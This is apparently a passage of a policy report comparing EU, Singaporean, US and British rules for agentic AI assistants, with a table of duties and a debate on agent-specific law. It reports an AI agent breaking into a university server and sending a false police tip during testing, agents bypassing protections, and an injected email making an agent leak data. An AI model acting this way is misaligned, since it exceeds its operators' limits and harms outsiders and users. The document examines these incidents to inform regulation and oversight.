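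Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps. Organisations should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train users and inform them about the agent. The framework closely resembles the OpenAI paper but puts more weight on training. Users who know what an assistant can do will probably set better limits.

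American agencies have concentrated on technical standards. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, aims to promote industry-led standards, shared protocols that let different agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST plans to produce "voluntary guidelines" rather than rules.

Its identity project is meant to help an airline tell whether the traveller or an assistant bought a seat. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could apply to agents. This was a draft for public comment, and airlines don't have to adopt anything that results from it.

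The most concrete American text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to shut them down quickly. Muse's Sentinel is one such gateway.

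The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Claude's break-in to a university server during Anthropic's testing fits this definition well. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify, because Claude's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, but the agencies list unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example of a control incident.

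If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and tricks an agent into leaking data, the agencies don't treat the leak itself as a control incident, because the agent was following the attacker's instruction. It would still be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but a company that counts only control incidents would miss one of the main dangers for a personal assistant.

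After an incident, the company should collect evidence, stop the activity, and check that its containment works before restarting the agent. It should also inform affected people, the government, and the public. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, such as a strange email from an assistant they have never used.

NIST is still working out the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, a question OpenAI's researchers raised in 2023. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clarifying these responsibilities among future work.

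### Britain applies its existing law

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, so its regulators have mostly explained how current law covers agents. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which tells businesses that they are responsible if their agents do something illegal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), this holds even when another company designed or supplied the agent.

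Under the CMA's guidance, a travel agency should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI agent, train the agent to respect their rights, monitor its work and fix problems quickly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding. However, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying consumer law.

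That guidance is for businesses whose agents deal with customers. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) also considers assistants that act for the consumer. It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" if its maker profits from steering purchases, and that users may find personalised steering hard to notice. An agent that misleads or pressures people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break existing law. The paper also warns that users may stay with a bad assistant if they can't move its memory to a competitor.

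*AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO, the data-protection regulator, contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. An ICO director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO is making enquiries and hasn't found that anyone broke the law. In October it also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code, which would carry more legal weight than the existing papers.

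The CMA and ICO work with the financial and communications regulators, the FCA and Ofcom, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* is meant to inform debate, so it creates no duties, but it describes what the regulators want to see. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights auditable records, access to personal data only when a task needs it, and clear thresholds for handing a decision to a person. Where a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, that person must have real involvement in it.

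DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, introduces the regulators' joint statement on how existing law applies to personal assistants. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects from companies that launch these products, and complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

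The FCA published its own expectations on 24 November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so it could matter to OpenAI or Meta if their assistants handle people's finances in Britain. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and gives examples of good and poor practice.

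### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies without a law specific to agents, because it can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

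Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for information, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law.

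Public reports don't show how much of the investigation concerns agents. The request about safety incidents could easily cover them, since several of Anthropic's disclosed incidents involved agents acting on real websites. But the investigation began in the summer, before OpenAI launched dots or Anthropic announced Duet, so neither product could have prompted it. The FTC may have widened its questions since then.

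The FTC's power to act against deception could matter a great deal for assistants. OpenAI has told users that dots ask before making a payment. If dots regularly paid without asking, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive, even though no American rule requires an approval prompt. The risk of FTC action over such statements also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### Duties compared

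The table covers the EU AI Act, Singapore's framework, US federal guidance, and British regulators' papers and the law underlying them. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Duty | EU | Singapore | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary | Papers voluntary; consumer and data-protection law binding |
| Permission | Nothing specific to ordinary errands | Limit the agent's powers | Give only the access a task needs | Limit access to personal data |
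| Human oversight | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | People accountable at critical points | — | Real involvement in decisions with serious effects |
| Stopping | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | — | Be able to block or end activity quickly | — |
| Logging | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | — | Collect and keep evidence of incidents | Keep auditable records |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents: the most capable models now, high-risk systems from December 2027 | — | Tell affected people, government and the public | Report many personal-data breaches to the ICO, normally within 72 hours |

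The measures in the "stopping" row offer little help to a user whose assistant is deleting their email. The row's only binding duty takes effect in a year and doesn't cover ordinary email. The American practice is voluntary and was written mainly for training and testing.

Reporting deadlines also don't ensure that companies discover incidents quickly. When the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, the makers of those systems will usually have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. Anthropic would have met that deadline with the false police tip, because most of the delay came before it discovered the tip. Rules would also need to require companies to look for incidents.

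### Whether agents need their own rules

The case for relying on existing law is that it applies to what happens to people, whatever technology is involved. A misleading sales pitch harms a customer in the same way whether it comes from a person or an AI agent. Regulators can also act under existing law immediately, as the FTC and ICO have, while the EU has had to postpone detailed rules it passed only in 2024.

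Agents are also hard to define. Shavit and colleagues found no clear line between agents and other AI systems, because goals, surroundings and supervision vary by degree. The DRCF paper uses five levels, from "tool" to "autonomous actor", according to the law firm Ashurst. A personal assistant can move between levels within an hour if it summarises one email, drafts a reply to another and pays a bill. A law that assigned each product a single level would be too strict for summarising emails or too lax for paying bills.

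Supporters of new duties reply that existing law has few rules on the controls that matter most in an always-on product. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that some agents pause before each action while others complete whole tasks unsupervised. How much an agent does unsupervised is a design choice, and it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user makes it. Privacy International similarly complained that OpenAI's earlier agent, which asked before taking "consequential actions", left users to weigh the risks of sharing their data.

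Two groups that advise the European Commission also argued in November that traditional guard rails no longer suffice, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). They want stronger testing and oversight for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. An agent's overnight payment could be both highly autonomous and difficult to reverse without being on the EU's high-risk list.

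In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Uncertainty about who pays after harm also weakens a company's reason to prevent that harm. The ICO insists that current law applies, but it has told the government that some model-training practices are technically hard to reconcile with that law.

Loosemore notes that people will also use assistants to claim benefits and deal with other public services. Consumer law wasn't designed for these uses, where a mistake can be far more serious than a bad purchase. Loosemore argues that the British government should set its own terms before technology companies set them in practice.

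Lawmakers could avoid much of the trouble with definitions by attaching new duties to actions. A law could require any software that spends a person's money or writes to others in their name to have a stop command that doesn't depend on the model, and to give the user a receipt for each action. Companies already have most of the necessary parts, so this should cost them little. Requiring a delay before irreversible overnight actions would probably also protect users better than requiring them to approve everything.
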